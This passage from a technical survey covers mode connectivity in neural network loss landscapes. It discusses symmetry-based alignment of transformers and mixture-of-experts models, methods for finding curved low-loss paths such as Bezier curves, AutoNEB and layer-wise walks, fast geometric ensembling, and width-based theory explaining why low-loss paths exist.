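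A third possibility is that other symmetries contribute to the barrier. Rescaling a network's units or moving a feature from one layer to another can leave the network's function unchanged, and reordering the units can't undo either change. Ainsworth and colleagues think permutations are a necessary part of the explanation but not all of it. No experiment has distinguished between these three possibilities for networks of ordinary width.

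### Transformers can also be rotated

Transformers have rotational symmetries as well as reordering ones. Each block reads from and writes to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. Before a block reads the stream, many models apply RMSNorm, which divides the list by its root-mean-square size. Rotating the list doesn't change that size, so if every block writes its output in rotated coordinates and reverses the rotation when it reads, the model computes the same function.

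On a straight line, these rotations can create a barrier just as swapped units do. Suppose one part of a model writes a pair of numbers and another part reads it back unchanged. An equivalent model rotates the pair by an angle θ when writing and rotates it back when reading. At the midpoint between the two models, the reader receives the original pair multiplied by

cos²(θ/2)

Half the signal is left for a rotation of 90 degrees, and none for 180 degrees. Increasing the angle gradually would connect the two models by a curve with no rise in loss.

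Attention has a further symmetry. Each attention head compares positions in the text using the product of its query matrix and its transposed key matrix. This product stays the same if we multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix M and the key matrix by the transposed inverse of M. The two matrices that carry information out of the head have the same kind of symmetry.

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) uses these symmetries to align independently trained models. Its version of weight matching finds the rotation that brings the two models' residual-stream weights closest together, then matches attention heads and hidden units. A second method, learned matching, starts from that result and trains the transformations. At each step it picks a random point between 40% and 60% of the way along the straight line between the aligned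 models, measures the loss there on a batch of training data, and adjusts the transformations to lower it, without changing the function either original model computes.

The table shows loss barriers on test data for six-layer models.

| Model | Dataset | No alignment | Weight matching | Learned matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Vision transformer | CIFAR-100 | 2.46 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
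| GPT-2 | BookCorpus | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 |

When Theus and colleagues let learned matching reorder the residual stream but not rotate it, barriers of 0.45, 0.53 and 1.58 remained. So reaching zero barrier in the vision transformers required rotations, at least with this method.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large language models use mixture-of-experts layers, which replace one feedforward network with several smaller ones, called experts. A gate sets the weight of each expert's output. Reordering the experts doesn't change the layer's output as long as the gate's outputs are reordered to match, and neither does reordering the hidden units inside each expert.

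In *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) match the experts first and then the units inside them. To compare experts, they use either the gate's weights or a summary of each expert's weights that doesn't depend on the order of its units. Four experts have only 24 possible orders, so they could check the method's choice against all of them. On average, it ranked among the best five. A poor order of experts could be nearly as bad as no alignment, even when the units inside were matched afterward.

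In vision transformers with two to six layers, trained on CIFAR-10, alignment reduced the average loss barrier to 4–11% of its original height, depending on which layer contained the experts. However, Tran and colleagues created these models by inserting new expert layers into a trained transformer and training only those layers, with different random seeds. The models therefore shared all their other weights, which probably made alignment easier.

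### Models with billions of weights

*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) extended learned matching to much larger models. Its method adds the symmetries inside attention heads and learns transformations for both models instead of only one. The paper used published pairs of models with the same design, such as a Pythia model trained on a text collection and another trained on a deduplicated version of it. The table shows the loss barriers before and after alignment, measured on ImageNet for the vision transformer and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for the language models.

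| Model | No alignment | Learned matching of both models |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Large | 6.47 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 0.23 |
| Hugging Face, 1.8 billion weights | 7.50 | 0.55 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | 1.53 |

ViT-Large's accuracy was at least 69% at every point tested along the aligned line, but 0.1% or less along much of the unaligned line. The original models scored 86% and 83%.

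OLMo-7B has a much higher barrier than Pythia-6.9B, which is about the same size, so size alone doesn't determine the barrier's height. Li and Shen suggest that differences in training data, initialization and optimization may be responsible.

Transforming both models instead of one lowered the barrier for Pythia-1B from 0.28 to 0.23. Li and Shen prove that a single transformation of one model can always achieve the same result as transforming both, so the improvement must come from an easier optimization problem.

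### Does learned alignment find a match or create one?

If two models have learned the same internal structure in different coordinates, aligning them could reveal that shared structure. But a model has so many equivalent versions that training might also find one that happens to average well with the other model on a particular dataset. For Pythia-1B, the rotation of the residual stream has about 2 million adjustable numbers, and the output side of the attention heads adds about 8 million.

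Theus and colleagues' results on small transformers provide some evidence that a match between the networks already exists. Weight matching, which uses no data, removed most of the barrier. Learned matching then left the order of heads and hidden units essentially unchanged and mainly adjusted the rotation, mostly by less than 45 degrees.

Weight matching did almost nothing to lower the barrier in the larger models. For Pythia-1B, the barrier was 4.60 without alignment and 4.75 after weight matching, so nearly all of the improvement came from training on WikiText.

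The loss near the ends of the line also suggests that the transformations adapted to that dataset. Li and Shen report perplexity, which is the exponential of the cross-entropy, so lower is better. The two Pythia-1B models each had a perplexity of about 17.7 on WikiText. It fell to 13.0 one tenth of the way along the aligned line, then rose to 22.3 at the midpoint. BUMP might explain a little of the initial improvement, but the drop is far larger than the gains Kiss and colleagues found. In cross-entropy, the barrier is 0.23 when measured from the original models, but the loss rises by 0.54 from the low point near one end to the midpoint.

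Tests on other tasks show that a low barrier on one dataset can guarantee little about performance elsewhere. The table gives accuracy in percent on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Random guessing would score about 50 on PIQA and 25 on the other two.

| Pythia-1B | PIQA | SciQ | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.0 | 83.9 | 56.7 |
| Interpolated, no alignment | 54.4 | 35.5 | 29.1 |
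| Interpolated, both models aligned | 56.4 | 64.4 | 37.2 |

Alignment recovered a good part of the accuracy on SciQ but little on the other two sets. Li and Shen point out that they trained the transformations on only a few hundred million tokens, with no examples of these tasks, so more varied training data might help. Learning the alignment on one kind of text and measuring the barrier on another would test more directly whether the models share a structure. A useful control would apply the same training to two models that aren't expected to match, such as one trained on language and one trained on scrambled text.

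## How are curved low-loss paths between trained networks found?

To find a curved low-loss path, researchers usually start with the straight line between two trained networks, keep its ends fixed, and use gradient descent to move the points in between to weights with a lower loss. Two groups published such methods in 2018, and both connected image classifiers by paths along which the loss stayed close to its value at the ends. Later attempts to repeat this with independently trained networks sometimes failed. Newer methods that move a few layers at a time have been more reliable.

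*Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization* (2016) is the forerunner of these methods. In it, C. Daniel Freeman and Joan Bruna joined networks by chains of straight segments. Their method worked for a small image classifier on MNIST and a small language model, but on CIFAR-10 it had trouble keeping accuracy at even 80% along the path.

### Training a curve with one free point

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, choose a simple type of curve and train its shape. One choice is the quadratic Bezier curve. Between networks A and B, it is

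φ(t) = (1 − t)²A + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²B, for t between 0 and 1

Here θ is a list of weights as long as A or B. It pulls the curve toward itself, but the curve doesn't usually pass through it. The method looks for the θ that gives the lowest average loss over all values of t:

1. Place θ halfway between A and B, which makes the curve a straight line.
2. Pick a random t and set a network's weights to φ(t).
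3. Compute the gradient of the loss at φ(t) on a minibatch.
4. Use that gradient to move θ, then return to step 2.

The update in step 4 is

θ ← θ − η · 2t(1 − t) · ∇L(φ(t))

The factor 2t(1 − t) comes from the chain rule and is how far φ(t) moves when θ moves by 1. It is ½ in the middle of the curve and zero at the ends.

In the two-weight network, the solutions (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) have a barrier of 0.316 between them. Training starts with θ at (1.25, 1.25). If the first random t is 0.5, the gradient at φ(t) is about (1.41, 1.41). With a learning rate of 0.1, θ moves to (1.18, 1.18), and the loss in the middle of the curve falls from 0.316 to 0.226. The average loss is lowest when θ is near (0.76, 0.76), and the highest loss on the curve is then about 0.0001.

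The other choice is a chain of two straight segments that meet at θ:

φ(t) = (1 − 2t)A + 2tθ, for t up to ½

φ(t) = (2 − 2t)θ + (2t − 1)B, for t from ½

The training steps are the same as in ordinary training, except that each update is multiplied by 2t or 2 − 2t. An epoch of curve training usually takes less than 50% longer than an ordinary epoch, but the two end networks have to be trained first. Networks with batch normalization also need an extra pass over the data for each point tested on the curve, because the normalization constants differ from point to point.

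More flexible curves are possible too. Yu and Morozov (2026), in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, add sine waves to the straight line:

φ(t) = (1 − t)A + tB + b₁ sin(πt) + b₂ sin(2πt) + … + b₁₀ sin(10πt)

Every sine term is zero at t = 0 and t = 1, so the ends stay fixed whatever b₁ to b₁₀ are. The method minimizes the loss summed over 50 points, plus a small penalty on long paths.

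### Straight lines and trained curves compared

Garipov and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random initializations and connected each pair in three ways. The table shows the highest test error on each path, in percent.

| Network | Dataset | End networks | Straight line | Bezier curve | Chain with one bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 7.0 | 90.0 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
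| ResNet-158 | CIFAR-10 | 5.7 | 80.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 4.6 | 66.6 | 4.8 | 10.4 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-100 | 29.9 | 99.0 | 31.2 | 30.9 |
| ResNet-164 | CIFAR-100 | 24.4 | 98.8 | 26.1 | 26.1 |

Halfway along the straight line between two trained VGG-16 networks, the model did no better than random guessing on CIFAR-10. Its error never rose above that of the worse endpoint along the Bezier curve between the same two networks.

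The chain for Wide ResNet-28-10 is an exception, because its test error more than doubled at some point along the path, although its training error stayed at zero. The method only lowers the training loss, so test error can rise along a path even where training error stays low.

On CIFAR-10, the Bezier curves for the three networks in the table were 1.5 to 2.1 times as long as the straight line, and the chains were 1.8 to 3.5 times as long. In a separate test with a smaller network, widening the fully connected layers shortened the curves relative to the line and brought the highest loss along them closer to the loss at the ends.

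The method also worked for a recurrent network that predicts the next word of a text. Its test perplexity was about 79 at both ends of the path, rose to 616 on the straight line and reached only 84 on the Bezier curve.

Some points on the curves had a lower training loss than the networks at the ends. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the lowest loss on the Bezier curve was 0.028, compared with about 0.04 at the ends. The points in between had received extra training, while the ends stayed fixed.

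### The nudged elastic band

A low average loss doesn't rule out a short, high peak. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, instead look for the path whose highest point is as low as possible:

min over paths p from A to B of ( max over w on p of L(w) )

This path is called the minimum energy path. The term comes from chemistry, where such paths describe how molecules change from one stable form to another. The highest point on the path is called the saddle or the pass.

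The nudged elastic band, also from chemistry, approximates this path with a row of networks called pivots, which start out evenly spaced on the straight line from A to B. Each pivot then moves downhill, but only at right angles to the path. If τ is the direction of the path at a pivot p, scaled to length 1, the pivot moves along

−[∇L(p) − (∇L(p) · τ)τ]

The second term removes the part of the gradient that points along the path. Without it, the pivots would slide down from the pass toward the ends and leave none on the highest part of the path.

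In the two-weight network, a pivot a quarter of the way from (2, 0.5) to (0.5, 2) sits at (1.625, 0.875), where the downhill direction is (−0.74, −1.37). Part of this movement would slide the pivot back toward (2, 0.5). Removing that part leaves (−1.05, −1.05), which points across the valley toward its floor.

The original method uses springs between neighboring pivots to keep them spread out. Draxler and colleagues found no spring stiffness that worked well in all their experiments, so they spaced the pivots out again at each iteration.

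The loss can still be high between two pivots. The full algorithm, AutoNEB, therefore alternates between moving pivots and adding new ones:

1. Move the pivots for 1,000 or 2,000 steps.
2. Measure the loss at nine points between each pair of neighbors.
3. Add a pivot where the loss is well above the value interpolated from the two neighbors. The cut-off is 20% of the difference between the highest and lowest loss among the pivots.
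4. Repeat, for 14 rounds in total, lowering the learning rate twice along the way.

### Why the result is an upper bound

AutoNEB can get stuck on a path that peaks at a higher loss than necessary. That peak is still an upper bound on the true pass, which is the lowest maximum loss that any path between the two networks can have. If a path peaks at 0.03, the true pass is at 0.03 or below, provided that the measurements haven't missed a higher peak between the tested points.

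A search that finds only high-loss paths doesn't prove that a barrier exists. In the two-weight network, the straight line between (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) gives an upper bound of 0.316 on the barrier, and the Bezier curve gives one of about 0.0001, but the true value is zero. To show that a barrier is unavoidable, an argument must cover every path, as the one for the mirror-image solutions does.

Joining two paths also gives an upper bound for the networks at their ends. If the loss peaks at 0.03 on the path from A to B and at 0.05 on the path from B to C, then it peaks at 0.05 on the path from A to C through B. Draxler and colleagues used this to replace paths with high loss. They trained ten networks per architecture, which makes 45 pairs, but nine low-loss paths are enough to connect all ten networks. They first connected one network to each of the others, then repeatedly looked for a way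 around the path with the highest loss.

The table shows the average training loss of the networks and of the highest points on the paths that remained, along with the rise in test error in percentage points.

| Network | Dataset | Trained networks | Highest point | Rise in test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN with one convolutional layer, 12 channels | CIFAR-10 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 2.2 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.5 |
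| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-10 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.5 |
| DenseNet-40-12 | CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.3 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-100 | 0.353 | 0.544 | 1.4 |
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-100 | 0.043 | 0.298 | 2.0 |
| DenseNet-100-12-BC | CIFAR-100 | 0.005 | 0.022 | 0.8 |

Draxler and colleagues conclude that there are essentially no barriers between trained deep networks. This is fair if the loss along the paths is compared with that of an untrained network, which is about 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100, but less clear if it is compared with the loss of the trained networks. For ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, the loss at the highest point of the path is seven times the loss at its ends, and ordinary training fell below that level about halfway through the run.

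They also report that passes get lower as networks get wider and deeper. ResNet-56 is an exception, with higher passes than the shallower ResNet-44 on both datasets.

### The networks along a curve are different

Two networks can have many low-loss paths between them. Garipov and colleagues used different random seeds to train two one-bend chains between the same pair of VGG-16 networks. Both bends started at the same point but ended 29.6 apart, compared with a distance of 50 between the two end networks.

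A low-loss path would be less interesting if all its points were the same network written in different ways. Garipov and colleagues describe such a trivial path for ReLU networks without batch normalization. It goes from A to the origin by multiplying the weights of every layer by a number t that shrinks from 1 to 0, and the biases of layer i by tⁱ. This shrinks all the outputs by the same factor, so the predicted classes don't change until t reaches 0. The path then scales up from the origin to B in the same way. Accuracy stays high everywhere except at the origin, but the loss rises substantially as the outputs shrink.

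Loss stays low along the trained curves, while the networks' predictions change gradually. Garipov and colleagues showed this change by averaging the outputs of network A with those of the network at position t on the curve from A (t = 0) to B (t = 1). If the two networks made the same predictions, the average would be no more accurate than A alone. For ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, the error of the average began to fall at about t = 0.1, and from t = 0.4 on it was as low as for an ensemble of A and B.

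Izmailov, Garipov and Wilson point out in *Visualizing Mode Connectivity* that because A and B make different predictions, the predictions have to change somewhere on any path between them. On the trivial path, the whole change happens at the origin, whereas on the trained curve, networks fairly close to A already make usefully different predictions.

An ensemble of 50 networks along a one-bend chain had an error of 21.0%, compared with 22.0% for the two ends alone and 21.0% for three independently trained networks. The networks between the ends and the bend were overconfident, and correcting for this lowered the ensemble's error to 20.7%.

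### Fast geometric ensembling

If useful variety lies close to a trained network, an ensemble may not need several full training runs. Fast geometric ensembling (FGE), which Garipov and colleagues developed from this idea, doesn't construct a curve at all:

1. Train one network normally for about 80% of the usual time.
2. Raise and lower the learning rate in short cycles of 2 to 4 epochs.
3. Save a copy of the weights each time the learning rate reaches its lowest value.
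4. Average the outputs of the saved copies.

The high learning rate moves the weights to a new point, and the low one brings the loss back down. Snapshot ensembles, an older method, use cycles of 20 to 40 epochs from the start of training. For a version of ResNet-164, successive FGE copies were about 7 apart in weight space, and successive snapshots were about 40 apart.

The table shows test error on CIFAR-100, in percent, when each method gets the training time of a single network.

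| Network | Single network | Snapshot ensemble | FGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 27.4 | 26.4 | 25.7 |
| ResNet-164 | 21.5 | 20.9 | 20.2 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 19.2 | 17.9 | 17.7 |

On ImageNet, five epochs of FGE lowered the error of an already trained ResNet-50 from 23.9% to 23.3%.

FGE's advantage was smaller with more training time and an easier task. With three times the training time on CIFAR-10, three independent networks did better than FGE for both kinds of ResNet. FGE copies are less varied than independent networks. On CIFAR-100, two copies of ResNet-164 from the same run disagreed on 14.6% of test images, while two independent networks disagreed on 20.0%.

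FGE's success is poor evidence for curved paths between independent runs, because all its copies come from one run. The straight lines between successive copies even had lower loss than the copies themselves. The copies behave like checkpoints on opposite walls of one valley. This observation led some of the same researchers to average the weights of such copies instead of their outputs.

### Do the 2018 methods connect independent networks?

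Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, tried both methods again and had trouble with each.

The training script that Garipov and colleagues released uses the same random seed by default, so two runs start from the same initial weights unless the user changes the seed. Tian and colleagues trained two VGG-16 networks with the same seed, and the cosine similarity between them ranged from 0.45 to 0.98, depending on the layer. With different seeds, it was close to zero. When they tried to join the networks trained with different seeds, the training loss along the curve rose above 1.15.

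They conclude that the published curves joined closely related networks. The script doesn't establish this. It uses PyTorch, but Garipov and colleagues ran their curve experiments in TensorFlow and state that their networks had different initializations. The failed attempt does show that the method can miss a low-loss path between independent networks.

Tian and colleagues ran AutoNEB with the original code and settings to connect ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10. In four runs, the highest training loss on the path was 0.52, 0.54, 1.54 and 1.65, whereas Draxler and colleagues had reported an average of 0.032. Selection probably explains part of the gap, since the published average covers only the paths that remained after the search for detours. A single run of AutoNEB is therefore much less reliable than readers would expect from the published figures.

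### Moving a few layers at a time

Tian and colleagues developed a method that starts at network A and walks toward B. Each step has four parts:

1. Move some of the layers a small fraction of the remaining distance toward B, often 0.1%.
2. Rescale the weights in each of these layers so that their variance returns to its value in A.
3. Train the network briefly, until its loss falls below a set limit or a maximum number of training steps is reached.
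4. Rescale the weights again.

The rescaling is necessary because the weight vectors of two independent networks are almost perpendicular. Moving a vector 0.1% of the way toward a perpendicular vector of the same length shortens it by about 0.1%, and the method takes thousands of such steps. Without rescaling, the weights would shrink until the network became hard to train.

The order in which the method starts moving the layers matters most. It usually begins with the layers closest to the input and adds later ones in stages until all of them move together. Moving all the layers from the start worked for LeNet but failed for ResNet-18.

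In at least ten repetitions for each of three architectures on CIFAR-10, the training loss along the path stayed below 0.1. For ResNet-18 it stayed near 0.04, and further tuning reduced the maximum to 0.006. The method also connected networks trained with different learning rates and weight decay, after shrinking the weights of one network until their variance matched that of the other.

The comparison with AutoNEB is not entirely fair, because the ResNet-18 used here is much wider than ResNet-20, and wider networks tend to be easier to connect. The new method also took 21 hours on one processor, compared with about 6.5 for AutoNEB. Low training loss again didn't guarantee good results on new data, since ResNet-18's test loss rose along the path.

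### Generative and contrastive models

Almost all of these experiments used classifiers. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, applied the layer-by-layer method to a diffusion model (DDPM), which generates pictures by removing noise step by step, and to NanoCLIP, a contrastive model, which learns to match photographs with their captions. They trained two models of each kind with different random seeds, using photographs of flowers for the diffusion models, and searched for a path between the two.

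Yao and colleagues adapted the order in which they moved the layers to each network's design. The diffusion model first shrinks an image and then enlarges it, with direct connections between the matching stages. They moved these matching stages one after the other, from the outside of the network inward. NanoCLIP has separate parts for images and text, so they alternated between two image layers and one text layer. They also replaced SGD with AdamW in the brief training after each move.

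The table compares the worst values on their paths with those on paths from AutoNEB.

| Measurement | AutoNEB | Layer by layer |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model, highest training loss | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Diffusion model, highest test loss | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| NanoCLIP, highest training loss | 6.69 | 0.09 |
| NanoCLIP, lowest training accuracy | 5% | 95% |

A low-loss path connected each pair on the training data. To check for hidden barriers, Yao and colleagues tested 20 extra points between every two successive steps for NanoCLIP. The highest loss rose by less than 5.3%.

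The diffusion model did worse on new data. Its test loss reached 0.15 along the path, nearly as high as with AutoNEB, before returning to about 0.04 at the end. Yao and colleagues also generated 1,000 pictures from each of 41 points on the path and compared them with real photographs using the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of image quality. The pictures were generally worse between the ends of the path than at them, even though the training loss was about the same.

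The path also stopped slightly short of the second diffusion model. On the straight line from the last checkpoint to that model, the training loss rose to 0.038, compared with at most 0.034 on the path before it. This rise of 0.004 is weak evidence for Yao and colleagues' suggestion that the landscape near a trained model is more intricate than a flat basin.

Further tests measured how much each change to the method mattered. For the diffusion model, moving all layers at once raised the average training loss only from 0.025 to 0.031, and using SGD had a similar effect. For NanoCLIP, moving all layers at once more than doubled the loss, and using SGD raised it up to a hundredfold. Some of these tests covered only part of the path.

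These results come from one pair of models of each kind, so they show that such paths can exist but not how common they are. Earlier in 2026, Yu and Morozov had found paths between small autoencoders, which learn to compress and reconstruct images, although Yao and colleagues describe their own work as the first to go beyond classifiers.

Yu and Morozov also compared SGD with a quasi-Newton method, which uses estimates of the Hessian to choose its steps, for training the autoencoder and three classifiers on MNIST. The paths they found between SGD-trained networks tended to have lower peaks than those between networks trained with the quasi-Newton method. The quasi-Newton networks were also further apart. The optimizer therefore affects how easily two networks connect, as does their design.

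### From curves to surfaces and volumes

Low-loss regions can have more than one dimension. Suppose a linear network has three hidden units, with input weights u₁, u₂ and u₃ and all output weights fixed at 1. For an input of 1, its output is u₁ + u₂ + u₃. If the target is 1, the settings (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) all have zero loss, and so does every point of the flat triangle between them, because its coordinates add up to 1.

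*Large Scale Structure of Neural Network Loss Landscapes* (Fort and Jastrzebski, 2019) models the low-loss part of the landscape as a set of high-dimensional wedges that join into one large structure. The model predicts that low-loss regions should connect whole groups of solutions as well as pairs, and the paper's experiments confirmed this.

In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (2021), Benton, Maddox and colleagues build low-loss regions from simplexes. A simplex is a triangle, a tetrahedron or the equivalent shape in more dimensions, and each point in it is a weighted average of the corners. Simplexes joined at shared corners, edges or faces form a simplicial complex, and Benton and colleagues found low-loss complexes that connect many independently trained networks.

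"Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling" describes a method that starts from one trained network and finds a low-loss simplex in only a few more epochs. An ensemble of networks from such simplexes was more accurate than an ensemble of independently trained networks, and its confidence matched its accuracy better.

### A trained curve is not a prediction of where SGD goes

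The free point θ of a Bezier curve has as many adjustable numbers as the network, and training adjusts all of them to lower the loss between two chosen ends. This much freedom also allows much stranger loss patterns than a low-loss curve. In *Loss Landscape Sightseeing with Multi-Point Optimization*, Skorokhodov and Burtsev (2019) trained sets of weights so that the loss formed chosen patterns. According to Izmailov and colleagues, the two found a plane with a matching loss surface for every picture they tried.

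The low-loss curves still exist, and a single one is enough to show that two networks are connected. But the search picks out only a few of an enormous number of possible paths, so it gives little information about the landscape that SGD typically encounters.

The search also uses information that SGD lacks. The curve methods are given both endpoints at the start, and the layer-by-layer method moves toward B at every step. An ordinary run that has reached A has no such target. In the two-weight network, gradient flow that reaches the valley floor at (2, 0.5) stops there instead of continuing toward (0.5, 2), because the gradient is zero. SGD could still drift along such a floor because of noise or differences in sharpness, but only measurements of SGD's own movement can show whether it does.

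## Why do low-loss paths exist, and when do they not?

Low-loss paths exist largely because trained networks have more units than they need. A spare unit can take over another unit's role without changing the network's output, which frees the other unit to change. Without spare units, solutions can lie in separate regions, with a barrier on every path between them. Mathematicians have proved several versions of this, but most of the theorems apply to networks far wider or far simpler than those in use.

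### What a spare unit makes possible

The linear network with two hidden units is the simplest example. If its input weights are b₁ and b₂ and its output weights are a₁ and a₂, its loss for an input and a target of 1 is

(1 − a₁b₁ − a₂b₂)²

Rotating both vectors together, with a = b = (cos t, sin t), connects the solutions (1, 0) and (−1, 0) at zero loss, although the straight line between them has a barrier of 1. The curve is 1.57 times as long as the line. With only one hidden unit, no zero-loss path connects the corresponding solutions.

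The rotation mixes the two units, which works only because the network is linear. Five straight segments also join the solutions, using moves that work for nonlinear units too:

1. The second unit has an output weight of 0, so move its input weight from 0 to −1.
2. Shift the output weights from (1, 0) to (0, −1).
3. The first unit now has an output weight of 0, so move its input weight from 1 to −1.
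4. Shift the output weights from (0, −1) to (−1, 0).
5. Move the second unit's input weight back to 0.

The output is 1 throughout. Steps 1, 3 and 5 change a unit that contributes nothing to the output. Steps 2 and 4 change only the output weights, and the output is linear in those, so a convex loss can't rise above the higher of its values at the two ends of the step. Many existence proofs combine these two kinds of step.

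Freeman and Bruna (2016), in *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization*, proved that in a linear network with squared error, a path connects any two settings of the weights without the loss rising above the higher of their two losses, if every hidden layer has more units than the smaller of the input and output. The network with two hidden units meets this condition, since its input and output each have size 1.

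Wide layers don't guarantee that all minima are connected. Zhao and colleagues found that the minima of a two-layer linear network with square weight matrices and full-rank data form two separate pieces. With l layers, there are 2^(l−1) pieces, however wide the layers are. A ten-layer network of this kind has 512 pieces even at a width of 1,000, because its hidden layers are no wider than its input and output.

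### Networks that can lose half their units

Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets*, extended the two moves to deep ReLU networks. They call a solution ε-dropout stable if removing half the units and rescaling the rest raises the loss by at most ε. This must hold for the last hidden layer alone, for the last two together, and so on back to the first. In the example above, the solution with all four weights equal to √½ is dropout stable with ε = 0. Each unit contributes half the output, so removing one and doubling the other's contribution leaves the output unchanged.

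They prove that a path joins any two ε-dropout-stable networks A and B without the loss rising more than ε above the higher of their losses. The path has four stages:

1. Compress A into half of its units, working back from the last hidden layer.
2. Build the compressed version of B in the free units, with output weights of zero.
3. Shift the output weights from A's half to B's half.
4. Move B's units to their proper positions, using the free half as temporary storage, and expand B to its full size.

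The number of straight segments in the path grows with the network's depth. Ten segments are enough at any depth under a stronger assumption called noise stability, which means that small random disturbances in one layer hardly affect later layers. A straight low-loss path can then connect a network to its compressed version.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested these assumptions on image classifiers. Convolutional networks with 32 filters per layer were fairly dropout stable on MNIST, even though they were trained without dropout, which randomly switches units off. For two VGG-11 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with dropout, the loss stayed fairly low along the constructed path but reached 2.34 on the straight line between them, where accuracy fell as low as 10%.

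### Why SGD solutions might have spare units

Shevchenko and Mondelli (2019), in *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, derived dropout stability from SGD itself. Their simplest network averages the contributions of N hidden units:

G(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢ σ(x, wᵢ)

In a very wide network of this kind, no single unit has much influence on the output, and during SGD the units behave almost like independent samples from one distribution, so the average over half of them is close to the average over all of them. However many units are removed, if M remain, the loss changes by at most a constant times √(log M / M), plus a term that vanishes as the learning rate shrinks.

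For two SGD solutions, this gives a path of seven segments on which the loss rises by at most a constant times √(log N / N), where N is the network's width, plus the same kind of learning-rate term. Widening the network from 1,000 to 100,000 units lowers the width term about eightfold. In deeper networks the corresponding term is √((d + log N) / N), where d is the largest of several dimensions, including that of the input. The width must therefore be well above d for this term to be small.

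The theorems assume squared error and a single pass through the data. The result for deeper networks also assumes that the first and last layers stay at their initial weights. The constant in the two-layer bound grows exponentially with the cube of the training time, so it could be very large.

The experiments relaxed several of these assumptions by using ReLUs and cross-entropy loss and training every layer. When each hidden layer had 12,800 units, removing half of the units raised the error by 0.35 percentage points for a two-layer network on MNIST and by 3.6 points for a four-layer network on CIFAR-10.

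Shevchenko and Mondelli also joined networks with 3,200 units per layer whose initial weights came from different distributions. The final weights still had different distributions, so no reordering of units could turn one network into the other. Yet the error stayed roughly constant along the path between them, which shows that a low-loss path can join solutions that are not rearrangements of each other.

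### One layer wider than the training set

A different approach makes no assumption about how SGD trains the network. *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (2021) proves that a single layer with N + 1 units, where N is here the number of training examples, is enough to make every sublevel set of the training loss connected. All global minima, including those that SGD would never find, then lie in one valley. The earlier *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (2019) required 2N units.

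The extra width helps because a layer with N units can usually produce N independent patterns of activity over N examples. The weights after that layer can then adjust the output for each example separately.

With exactly N units, the sublevel sets can be disconnected. The linear example has one training example, so N = 1, and its solutions form two separate branches with one hidden unit but are connected with two. The same happens with leaky ReLUs, which leave positive inputs unchanged and multiply negative ones by a small positive number. The theorem covers these but not ordinary ReLUs, because it requires a strictly monotonic activation.

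### Barriers that shrink with width

Freeman and Bruna studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer of m units and n inputs. They used squared error with a penalty on the output weights, and limited the length of each unit's input weight vector. They proved that any two such networks with loss at most λ are connected by a path on which the loss exceeds λ by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as m^(−1/n) as m grows.

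The proof relies on the fact that, as the number of units grows, some of their input weight vectors must point in nearly the same direction. Merging such units barely changes the output and frees the others to form a small reference network. Both original networks can reach this reference network, so joining the two routes gives a path between the originals.

*From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (Baturin, 2026) replaces squared error with losses of bounded slope, such as two-class cross-entropy. The proof first lengthens every active input weight vector to length 1 and shrinks its output weight to compensate. The vectors then lie on the surface of a sphere, which has one dimension fewer than the space around it, and the rate improves to m^(−1/(n−1)) at a fixed loss level above the best achievable loss. Near the best achievable loss, the guaranteed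 rate is m^(−1/(n+1)).

With a single input, there are only two directions, so the active units of any network can be merged into two. Four units are then enough to remove the barrier completely.

For images, these rates are far too slow to be useful. At a fixed loss level, halving Baturin's bound with n inputs requires 2^(n−1) times as many units, which is 8 times as many for four inputs and about 10^236 times as many for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. The bound is weak partly because it covers every pair of low-loss networks, including those that training would never produce.

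In Baturin's experiments, the barriers were much lower than the bounds suggest. The experiments used 900 pairs of networks with one, two or four inputs and 8 to 128 hidden units. At widths of 16 and above, the loss along the better of the paths found by two methods exceeded the chosen level by at most 0.000017 for every pair. Loss along the straight lines exceeded it by 0.003 to 0.096. At a width of 8, some pairs with two or four inputs still had large barriers.

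These results don't test the predicted rate, because the penalty had already switched off many units. At widths of 32 and above, every trained network had at least four unused units. The experiments therefore support the role of spare units more than they support any particular formula for width.

### Curves from symmetries

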